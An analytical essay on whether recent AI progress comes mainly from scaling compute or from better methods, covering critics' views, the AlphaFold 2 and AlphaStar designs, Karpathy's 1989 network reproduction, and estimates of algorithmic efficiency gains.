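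Ilya Sutskever's position is the most moderate of the five. He co-authored the AlexNet paper, was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, in which people tried many things to see what worked, and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He said companies chose scaling because it was a low-risk investment, since more compute and data reliably gave a better model. But data for pre-training is finite, and he doubts that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He expects a return to research, "just with big computers". Unlike Marcus, he has great faith in deep learning, and he thinks companies will keep improving their models in the meantime.

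Hooker, LeCun, Jones and Sutskever have all founded companies that will raise money more easily if investors think the field needs new ideas. The largest AI companies have the opposite interest, so there is reason to check the claims on both sides.

### The abilities that scaling has not supplied

Despite their differences, these critics point to similar gaps, including continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience without losing existing knowledge. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can use information in its current text, including notes it wrote earlier, but doing so doesn't change its parameters. Further training does change them, but it can overwrite old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutskever thinks continual learning matters more than broad knowledge. A person knows far less than a language model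 but can learn a new job, and he imagines even a superintelligent system starting work like an eager fifteen-year-old who still has a lot to learn.

Models still struggled to learn from experience in Epoch's board game test of July 2026. Fortune (2026) describes several new companies seeking a solution, including Hooker's Adaption Labs and a start-up founded by Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, claims in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with a method he and Javed are developing. Sequoia is an investment firm, and the claim would not count for much until independent researchers showed the method working in a large model. The critics' case still looks stronger on learning from experience than on any of the other gaps.

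Data efficiency is harder to judge. Somers wrote in 2017 that a deep-learning system might need 40 million pictures of hot dogs to recognise one, while a two-year-old needs to see only one hot dog. AlphaGo Zero played 2.5 million games before it became superhuman, which Carey calculated would take a person about 300 years at an hour per game. The hot dog comparison is out of date, because a trained model can now often do a new kind of task after a few examples in its instructions. Claude Opus 5's high score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles is good evidence of this.

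But Opus 5 had already been through enormous amounts of training before it saw the puzzles. Sutskever points out that a teenager has seen only a tiny fraction as much data as a model sees in pre-training and knows much less, yet understands it more deeply and avoids mistakes that AI systems make. One explanation is that people inherit much of their learning through evolution. He finds that plausible for vision and movement, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. He concludes that people probably have a better general way of learning, though he allows that neurons may do more computation than we think. High benchmark scores do not resolve this objection, because they measure what a model can do after training without accounting for how much data it needed.

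Sutskever considers unreliable generalisation the most basic problem. A model can do well on hard programming tests, yet introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He suspects this is partly because developers design reinforcement learning exercises with the benchmarks in mind. The resulting model is like a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a naturally gifted student who practised for 100 hours.

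The 2026 evidence on generalisation is mixed. The reported solutions to Erdős's problems, if correct, are evidence that models generalise well. But Opus 5's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 carried over only weakly to the similar private games of Witness, and Naam found much shorter time horizons in real research work than in METR's tidier tests. Models clearly generalise far better than they did when Marcus wrote his list, but success on a well-specified task still does not reliably predict success on a messier version of it.

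Marcus complained about data and generalisation in 2018, and these gaps have lasted through eight years of rapid progress. That supports the claim that the fundamentals have changed little, but it also counts against the expectation that the gaps would soon stop progress.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The student predicted that developers would not be able to make models a thousand times larger again. Measured by parameter count, this looks right. Google's PaLM, among the largest language models when the post appeared, had 540 billion parameters. A model a thousand times larger would have 540 trillion, and no company has announced one close to that size. Even if models quadrupled in size every year, they would grow only 256-fold in four years, and Hooker forecast in February 2026 that no frontier laboratory would quadruple its model's size in the following year.

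If the largest training runs have kept to Globaia's trend of fivefold growth a year since the post appeared, their compute has grown by about the factor the student ruled out for model size. Fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 625 in four years and by 1,000 in about four years and four months. Developers could reach this without enormous models by training on more data. Chinchilla, one of the student's own examples, was smaller than GPT-3 but was trained on several times as much text.

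The student also wrote that no one was willing to spend billions of dollars on a training run yet. That was true in 2022 and may have stayed true for some years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of training a frontier system at hundreds of millions of dollars, more than ten times the student's figure for 2022. Total spending on experiments is much higher. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on them, not counting the cost of running its models for customers.

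The statement about single runs proved more accurate than the reasoning behind it. The student thought budgets were near their limit because AI services made no money. One commenter also doubted that budgets would rise much further, but said they could if more useful models brought in revenue that attracted more investment, which is roughly what happened.

The clearest failure was the prediction that gains would not accelerate over the next few years. It looked reasonable for almost two years, but the best score on Epoch's index has risen about twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. The student also expected slower growth in the most-studied areas, yet programming and mathematics, both heavily studied, have seen some of the fastest gains. Doubts about the index's scale make the size of the speed-up uncertain, but the forecast of no acceleration was still wrong.

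The student's claim that new ideas had become scarce could still be true. The forecast depended on both scarce ideas and limited budgets, and the budgets grew, so it could fail even if ideas were scarce. Under the hypothetical scaling law in the first section, increasing compute fivefold every year would lower a model's loss by about 7% a year without any new methods.

This defence makes the scaling-only view impossible to disprove if its supporters blame every slowdown on a lack of ideas and credit every gain to money. A fair test has to compare what older and newer methods achieve with the same compute. METR's judgement that compute growth did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic is based on a partial test of this kind, and it is evidence against a purely financial explanation.

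Sutskever points out that AlexNet's developers used two graphics chips and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, so a good idea does not need the largest computer in the world. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard design only after people tested it with increasing amounts of compute. Larger budgets may therefore help researchers find out which ideas work, but Sutskever worries that they have also led everyone to work on the same thing, leaving the field with more companies than ideas.

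## What counts as a fundamental advance

Whether AI research is short of new ideas depends partly on which ideas count. In summarising the 2022 argument, Gwern classed the transformer among relatively small innovations that let companies use a surplus of computing power. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who says he is not remotely an expert, thinks that replacing LSTMs with the transformer made a huge difference and that later changes to the core learning method have added much less. Both writers credit the transformer with making large amounts of compute useful, but they differ on whether that makes it a big idea.

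### Five tests

One test is whether the work introduced a new principle. Convolutional networks slide the same small grid of weights across every part of an image, so a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. This seems to qualify as a new principle, although Kunihiko Fukushima had built a similar network by 1980. The transformer is harder to classify. Researchers had added attention to translation networks about three years earlier, and the transformer's designers kept attention but removed the running memory those networks used. The design as a whole could count as a new principle, even though it rearranged existing components.

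In *Deep Learning: Our Miraculous Year 1990-1991* (2020), Jürgen Schmidhuber claims that his group in Munich published many of the ideas behind deep learning within twelve months. He is not a neutral judge of his own team's work. But a reader with a strict enough definition of a fundamental advance could date most of the field's principles to around then, and would have to conclude that fundamental research had stalled for thirty years. A definition that strict is of little use for judging whether anything changed in 2020 or 2024.

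Others judge a method by how many fields end up using it. The transformer passes this test, since people now use it for text, images, proteins and much else. Methods can take years to spread, so convolutional networks would have failed the test in 1995. Some people complain that companies merely apply one design to more problems. Under this test, those applications are evidence that the design, introduced in 2017, was a fundamental advance, though not that there have been others since.

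The test that comes closest to a measurement is whether a method makes the scaling law steeper or only saves a fixed share of compute. Take the invented law from the first section, L = 3.0 × (C / 10²⁰)^(−0.0458). A method that halves the compute needed has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at every budget. Suppose a different method leaves the loss at 10²⁰ FLOP unchanged but raises the exponent from 0.0458 to 0.055. To match it at budget C, someone using the old method needs a larger budget C′, where

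(C′ / 10²⁰)^0.0458 = (C / 10²⁰)^0.055

The gain, C′ / C, is therefore about (C / 10²⁰)^0.2, which grows with the budget.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from halving the compute needed | Gain from the steeper law |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10²² | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10²³ | 2 | 4.0 |

A researcher who compared the two methods at 10²⁰ FLOP would reject the better one, so nobody can apply this test properly until someone pays for large training runs. The test also doesn't suit work that aims at something other than a lower loss.

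Some people call an advance fundamental only if it makes possible a task that no earlier budget could have bought. Almost nothing meets that definition if it is taken literally, because an unlimited computer could solve many problems by brute force. For example, one could in principle simulate the physics of every atom in a protein, although *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes this as intractable even for moderate-sized proteins. If the definition considers only budgets that someone could have afforded at the time, AlphaFold 2 qualifies, but so does a sufficiently fast new chip, which people who hold the scaling-only view want to exclude.

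Finally, a fundamental advance might have to improve our understanding of why methods work. This criterion would exclude most of deep learning, where engineers usually find what works first and explain it later, if at all. It would include some work that produced no new kind of network.

### Six methods under the five tests

The Chinchilla rule of 2022 is an example. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that a developer with more compute should increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. With a hundred times the compute, the developer should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. Earlier advice was to make the model almost thirty times larger and train it on only about three and a half times as much text. Byrnes describes the rule as correcting a mistake that took years to find, partly because checking it required a series of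 very expensive training runs.

A mixture of experts is a transformer variant in which only some of the parameters process each token, so the model can be larger without needing more compute per token. The underlying idea dates from 1991. In learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce answers that the second network rates highly. Diffusion models, which date from 2015, learn to remove noise that developers added to pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

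| Method | New principle | Use in many fields | Steeper scaling law | Impossible before | Better understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Transformer | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Chinchilla rule | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | No | Partly | Probably not | No | No |
| Learning from human feedback | Disputed | Partly | Does not apply | For some tasks | No |
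| Diffusion models | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Partly |

Many of these entries are open to argument. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule pass the scaling test because, as Byrnes notes, both matter more as models grow. He estimates that mixture of experts gives a twofold or perhaps threefold saving, which looks more like a fixed saving than one that grows with scale. He lists learning from human feedback among the changes that don't make sense to express as efficiency gains. The best argument for calling it fundamental is that it lets people train a machine on tasks they can judge but can't define. In 2017 researchers used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula.

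The choice of test also affects the trend. If only new principles count, none of the listed methods from after 2017 qualifies, which fits the scaling-only view. If a steeper scaling law or better understanding is enough, methods from as late as 2022 qualify. Researchers disagree in the same way about the reasoning models that followed in 2024. Six methods are too few to establish a rate under any of the tests, and choosing six others could produce a different trend.

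### Were the celebrated results one giant transformer?

The doctoral student claimed that AlphaStar, AlphaFold 2 and DALL-E 2 each had a giant transformer at their core. This claim is easier to check because the systems' developers published the designs.

| System | Main components | Parameters | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Attention, a deep LSTM, a pointer network | 139 million | 12 agents, each on 32 TPUs for 44 days |
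| AlphaFold 2 | Evoformer blocks, a structure module | 93 million | 128 TPU cores for about 11 days |
| DALL-E 2 | A transformer, a mostly convolutional diffusion model, two enlarging networks | About 5.5 billion, plus a network that links text to images | Cost not published |

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as either AlphaStar or AlphaFold 2.

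AlphaStar uses a transformer to process the list of units on the battlefield, but an LSTM, an older design, carries the agent's memory through the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the agent needs only 55 million of its weights to play.

AlphaStar's training was giant. Each agent used 256 TPU cores and learned from 16,000 simultaneous matches. The twelve agents together used about 96 times as much TPU time as one training run of AlphaFold 2. The student acknowledged in the comments that AlphaStar was much smaller than GPT but much closer to it in training compute.

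DeepMind used the compute for a training scheme built for games like StarCraft. An agent that practises only against itself can cycle through strategies, learning A to beat B, C to beat A, and then B to beat C. DeepMind therefore created a league in which the main agents played past versions of themselves and "exploiters" trained to find their weaknesses. Imitating human games had already put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked players, and league training raised this to 99.8%. *SCC* describes a later agent that beat Grandmaster players with about a tenth of the computation. Its designers could learn from AlphaStar, and their result suggests that much of AlphaStar's computation went into finding out what worked.

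AlphaFold 2 fits the student's description least well. Its input is a protein's amino acid sequence, along with similar sequences from other organisms. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network keeps one table of the sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions. Its 48 Evoformer blocks update each table using the other. Some updates work on triangles, because the distances between any three positions have to be consistent. A structure module then places each amino acid in space, and the network feeds its result back through itself up to three more times, which the team calls recycling.

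Whether this is a transformer depends on how broadly one defines the word. *FastFold* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) calls it transformer-based, and *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review of computational modelling, describes it as two transformers. Jumper and colleagues describe the Evoformer as a new kind of block with both attention and non-attention components. It is certainly not giant. It has as many blocks as GPT-2 has layers, but each block has 1.8 million parameters, compared with 30.7 million in a GPT-2 layer.

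AlphaFold's size is about 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, not the student's estimate of around 10. That estimate is closer to the memory AlphaFold 2 needs during training, when the intermediate results of attention alone can exceed 20 gigabytes.

AlphaFold 2 was also a complete redesign by DeepMind rather than a larger version of its predecessor. The first AlphaFold used a convolutional network to predict distances between amino acids (*Before and after AlphaFold2*), and a separate optimisation step turned those predictions into a structure (Senior, 2020). In the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test of structure prediction, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

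Jumper and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one component at a time to see how much accuracy suffers. Many mechanisms contributed. For example, networks with only one of the two kinds of triangle update were still highly accurate, but networks with both did better. Most surprisingly, removing the attention mechanism that works directly in three dimensions hardly changed the accuracy as long as recycling stayed on, as Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who reviewed the paper before publication, points out in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*.

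Data mattered too. In a separate test, the team removed some of the databases in which the network finds similar sequences, without retraining it. Removing one large database lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, removing another lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Extra compute sometimes made almost no difference to accuracy. At CASP, DeepMind averaged over several passes through the network, but it later found that skipping this step made predictions eight times faster with little or no loss of accuracy.

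AlQuraishi credits AlphaFold 2 with "numerous conceptual innovations that have nothing to do with compute power" and thinks academic researchers would have needed at least five or six years to match it. His estimate is a guess, but he knew the field well and had built a rival system. His account and the ablations make AlphaFold 2 a strong counterexample to the claim that the hard part was fitting a transformer to the problem and the rest was scaling it up. It is weaker evidence that fundamental research was speeding up, because several of its best ideas, such as the triangle updates, are specific to geometry and would fail the test of use across many fields.

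DALL-E 2 falls between a fundamental advance and the scaling of an existing architecture. A transformer turns the caption into a compact description of an image, a diffusion model generates a small image from that description, and two more networks enlarge it. The first DALL-E was a single transformer with 12 billion parameters, more than twice the size of DALL-E 2. Scale still mattered, because developers trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images.

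The student's description fits Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and a fairly standard transformer design. It is a fair account of language models in those years, but the student was wrong to extend it to proteins, games and pictures.

### A network from 1989, trained again

In March 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, directly tested how much methods had improved by rebuilding a convolutional network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989 to read handwritten postcode digits. The 1989 network was probably the first practical use of a neural network that learned all its weights through backpropagation. People had set some of the weights in earlier networks by hand, according to Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), teaching materials that take students through the same exercise.

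The network has 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small greyscale images. The original data seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. LeCun's team had reported an error rate of 5.00% on the test images, and the rebuilt network's was 4.09%. Karpathy then added newer techniques. In the table, each of the first four changes includes the ones above it.

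| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 | 4.09% |
| Modern loss function | 87 | 4.38% |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's adjustments | 72 | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 | 2.19% |
| Dropout, with a simpler activation function | 32 | 1.59% |
| 1989 network with 50,000 training images | 54 | 2.74% |
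| All the newer techniques with 50,000 images | 24 | 1.25% |

Dropout switches off some units at random during training, so the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. The new loss function eliminated errors on the training images but slightly increased them on the test images. With so few errors, though, a difference of five could easily be due to chance.

Techniques developed over thirty-three years removed about 60% of the errors without a larger network or any new images. Training on seven times as much data without those techniques removed about a third. These gains overlap, because 29 of the 50 mistakes that the techniques eliminated disappeared when Karpathy shifted the images, which makes more data out of the same pictures. Once all the techniques were in place, the extra images removed only a quarter of the remaining mistakes.

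The techniques also needed more compute. Karpathy had to show the network each image 80 times instead of 23, and he estimated that this would have increased the original training time from three days to almost twelve. The basic version took 90 seconds on his laptop.

Karpathy also tried a tiny transformer of about the same size, and it did worse than the convolutional network. He noted that other famous inventions only become relevant in much larger models. The experiment is therefore a biased test of modern methods, because researchers developed many of them for networks that nobody could have trained in 1989. It is still good evidence that small technical improvements add up and that the basic approach has lasted. Karpathy concluded that not much had changed at the broadest level, and that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

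Twenty-three years passed between LeCun's 1989 network and AlexNet. In *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), LeCun called the history of neural networks "inextricable from hardware" and began his account with the perceptron, an early network whose weights were motor-driven dials. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, some six thousand times as many as the 1989 network, and trained on 1.2 million photographs. Its developers also used dropout, the simpler activation function and altered copies of the training images, three of the changes that later helped Karpathy. So even AlexNet, the standard example of an old idea that succeeded once chips improved, needed some new techniques.

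Recent breakthroughs are hard to count because a method's importance may become clear only years after its invention. In 2000, a careful observer listing the decade's advances in AI could reasonably have left out convolutional networks. A similar list for the 2020s may omit a method that nobody can yet afford to test at a large enough scale.

### Whether making scale work is research

Many engineers would object that "just scaling up" leaves out most of their work. Byrnes describes a company that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the figure drops to 40%. Much clever programming brings it back to 60%. To an outsider, the company seems to have bought more compute without improving its methods. A student who specialised in systems for machine learning pointed out that even Facebook had trouble training a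 model the size of GPT-3.

AlphaFold 2 is a good example, because the usual ways of spreading a large model across chips suit it badly. Pipeline parallelism cuts each batch of training examples into smaller pieces, but AlphaFold 2 loses accuracy with batches above 128, so on 128 chips each chip has only one example and there is nothing to cut. Splitting the attention calculation could use only four chips in part of the network. In a standard software framework, matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do best, took up only 14.7% of the training time. Cheng and colleagues gave every chip a full copy of the small model and divided up the large tables it works on. This and other improvements let them train on 512 graphics chips and cut the time from 11 days to 67 hours. *ScaleFold* (2024) reduced the first stage of training, which originally took about a week, to 10 hours.

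People who reserve "fundamental" for new principles can accept that this work is difficult and still exclude it. The faster AlphaFold 2 is the same model and learns the same things. Such savings also run out, as Byrnes argues, because a company can't use more than 100% of a chip or store a number in less than one bit. Engineers also have to redo much of the work for each new generation of hardware, which nobody has had to do for backpropagation.

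That reply works well for faster software, but less well for changes to the network that only matter at scale. In an online contest to train a small language model quickly, 21 changes cut the training time fifteenfold, or by about 12% each on average. Few people would call any one of them fundamental, yet together they achieved more than many single inventions. Residual connections, which give each layer a shortcut past the calculation, are harder to classify. In 2015 they made it practical to train networks with more than a hundred layers. They are useless in a network as small as LeCun's, and researchers developed them because very deep networks kept failing to train. Almost every transformer now contains them. But an LSTM already carried its state forward in a similar way, so a strict reader could call them an old principle.

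## How much comes from compute and how much from better methods

Researchers can estimate how much new ideas have contributed in total without agreeing on which ones are fundamental. The usual method resembles growth accounting in economics. Economists measure how much a country's output has risen, estimate how much of the rise extra workers and machines would explain, and attribute the rest to technology. AI researchers do the same with performance and training compute, and count any improvement that the added compute does not explain as algorithmic progress.

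Effective compute is compute multiplied by efficiency, so dividing the credit between them requires logarithms. If compute grows 100-fold and efficiency tenfold, effective compute grows 1,000-fold, or three factors of ten. Compute accounts for two of the three, so its share is two-thirds. If companies start to increase their budgets faster, the share due to methods falls, even if researchers are improving those methods as quickly as before.

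### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They gathered about 231 models with a known size, amount of training data, publication date and loss on standard collections of English text. They then fitted a scaling law:

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

Here N_eff is a model's effective number of parameters and D_eff is its effective amount of training data. Each is the actual value multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date. The formula therefore treats a 2020 model as having more parameters and more training data than a 2015 model with the same actual values. The growth rates that best fit the recorded losses are the estimate of algorithmic progress. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well they predicted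 the losses of models left out of the fit.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose about 2.8-fold a year. The first version of their paper gave a 95% range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The conference version widened this to a 90% range of 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to efficiency gains of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

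The paper's best-known figure is a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and point out that they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. The figure is also very sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of eight months gives a gain of about 12,000-fold, while seven and a half months gives about 22,000-fold.

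The split between compute and methods is less sensitive. Compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of that growth, while Ho and colleagues put its share at slightly under two-thirds. Yearly rates give a similar share of 57%, because compute grew fourfold a year, doubling every six months, while the gain from better methods was 2.83-fold a year.

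They also divided the credit for the fall in prediction error between pairs of models. They used Shapley values, which average how much each improvement helps across every possible order of adding the improvements. Larger models and more data accounted for 60% to 95% of the gains. That share was about 59% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, but about 93% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. In image classification, by contrast, Epoch AI credits compute and algorithms with roughly 45% each and larger datasets with the other 10%.

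The share of progress that comes from better methods could fall because methods improved more slowly, or only because budgets grew faster. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of algorithmic progress had changed by letting it differ before and after a cutoff, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The rate was higher after every cutoff, but only slightly, except for the 2017 cutoff. The test could easily miss a moderate change, so it gives only weak evidence against a slowdown and no strong evidence of a speed-up.

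### The trouble with comparing real models

Ideally, researchers would run old methods on new budgets and new methods on old ones. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind with SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Solvers from 2019 running on computers from around 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019, so better programs had helped about as much as better machines. Nobody has trained a recurrent network from 2012 on GPT-4's budget, so Ho and colleagues had to compare the models that developers chose to build.

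Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how laboratories' choices about how much data to use can distort the result. The fitted formula treats all laboratories in a given year as having equally good methods. Suppose one company has much better methods than its rival and stops after training on one trillion words because it is already ahead. The rival needs ten trillion to reach the same loss. An analyst who cannot see the methods concludes that ten times as much data achieved nothing. The formula then underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time, so algorithmic progress looks faster than it was.

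If the laboratories with the best methods instead use the most data, the formula underestimates algorithmic progress because it counts some gains from better methods as gains from data. Whitfill does not know which pattern is more common. In his simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when better methods went with more data and as 93% when they went with less. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much the laboratories differ.

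Ho and colleagues may have overestimated how fast methods improve. They estimated that the exponent β, which measures how much extra data helps, is about 0.04, but it is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the method fixed. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so a value nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Applied to the whole estimate, the correction would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years and raise compute's share from 57% to about 92%. Whitfill calls the argument very much a first pass, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data. The correction is probably too large, but nobody has shown by how much.

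Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 paper, concedes in his 2026 review for Epoch AI that the objection may be devastating. He still thinks efficiency is improving several-fold a year, because different approaches and some simple comparisons give rates of that size. For example, the small model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test with about the same training compute, which implies a two- to fivefold gain a year. His best guess for all training, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though he says this guess might change from day to day.

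If compute grows fivefold a year, as Globaia reports, and efficiency improves tenfold a year, compute accounts for 41% of the progress. The low end of Ho's range for efficiency gains puts compute's share at 70%, and the high end puts it at 29%. The older estimate of 2.83-fold covers pre-training and measures how well models predict ordinary text, while the newer estimate of tenfold includes post-training and relies largely on benchmarks, so the difference between them does not show acceleration.

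### A regression on 809 models

The strongest recent case for compute comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They excluded reasoning models. Their regression explains each score y, corrected for lucky guesses, as follows:

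ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Ten times as much compute raises it by 0.789, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The period term, which captures progress that all developers share, was 0.692 higher in the last period than in the first. Without better methods, developers would have needed 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5, times as much compute to get the same improvement. The midpoints of the two periods are a little over a year and a half apart, so the shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by somewhat more than three each year, close to the rate in the 2024 paper.

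The regression's term for the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, was already 0.702, so all of the measured shared progress had happened by then. The margins of error are wide enough to allow for some further progress, but these data show no sign that shared methods were improving faster by early 2025.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, with GPT-4.5, the top model of the last. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two. More compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's own techniques 0.3, while a model-specific term subtracted 1.3. According to this calculation, compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient.

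Compute matters less outside the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and compute, period and developer together leave 47% unexplained. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th. Some of these differences may reflect specialised training, but they could also create the selection problem that Whitfill described.

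### Checking the 5,000-fold increase

The frontier calculation assumes that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. The Llama figure is sound, since Meta trained 70 billion parameters on two trillion tokens, and the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI never published the equivalent numbers for GPT-4.5, and Mertens and colleagues use 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

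That is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, the run would have used about 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would reach only 1.4 × 10²⁷. Also, the first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in the same month as GPT-4.5.

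The error probably comes from the website LifeArchitect, whose estimates Mertens and colleagues had to rely on for large proprietary models. Its author, Alan D. Thompson, guesses the number of parameters and derives a first figure for training tokens from that guess, so an error in the parameters enters the compute estimate twice. He also notes that a mixture-of-experts model can have about ten times as many parameters in total as it uses to process each token. Putting the total into the usual rule would overestimate the compute by the same factor.

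With Epoch's figures, the increase from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 is about 150-fold to 680-fold. The table shows how this changes the split.

| Comparison | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, per year | 4 | 2.83 | 57% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2014 to 2023 | 1,000,000 | 22,000 | 58% |
| Mertens and colleagues, published figures | 5,000 | 7.5 | 81% |
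| The same, with the high estimate for GPT-4.5 | 680 | 7.5 | 76% |
| The same, with the low estimate for GPT-4.5 | 150 | 7.5 | 71% |
| Ho's 2026 guess, per year | 5 | 10 | 41% |

Compute is still the larger factor in the corrected rows, but it no longer accounts for more than the whole improvement. It contributes 1.7 to 2.2 of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds if the regression's other numbers stay the same. GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency also shrinks by about half or more, because much of it came from overestimating the compute the model used. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any of LifeArchitect's estimates, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier, so their broad conclusion does not depend on this one model.

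### What the remainder contains

The remainder includes everything the analyst did not measure, and Ho gives a good reason to doubt that new algorithms make up most of it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with other forms of attention, but the differences between the two designs look far too small to explain a millionfold gain.

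Ho thinks much of the difference is better training data, and says Beren Millidge makes the best argument for this. Developers used to train on text scraped from the web with little filtering. They now filter it heavily and add synthetic text, which AI models write, much of it aimed at tasks the finished model should do well. Companies also pay experts to write examples. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars by August 2025.

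Better data may explain why estimates from benchmarks are usually higher than estimates from loss. Training on thousands of worked chemistry problems should raise a model's score on a chemistry exam far more than it improves the model's predictions of Wikipedia articles. Ho and colleagues' formula cannot separate better data from better use of data. Ho is not fully convinced that data accounts for the gap, since some studies try to exclude models trained on synthetic text and still find very fast progress. One direct test would be to train an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute each time.

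People who hold the scaling-only view could reasonably say that part of the gains from data supports their view, because a company that pays thousands of experts for training examples is buying an improvement. Working out how to filter text or generate useful exercises is closer to research. The accounts classify both as algorithmic progress.

Distillation also hides some compute, because a distilled model's training total normally leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Totals for some leading models may have a similar omission. According to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI had been using GPT-4.5 internally to help train other models. If so, some of the compute behind those models is counted only under GPT-4.5, which makes them look more efficient than they were.

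*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attempts a rough breakdown of one drop in training cost. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in early 2019. Seven years later, Karpathy's small open project nanochat matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Steven Byrnes suggests four factors that multiply to 600.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Share of the saving |
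|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 | 25% |
| Engineering for particular hardware | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

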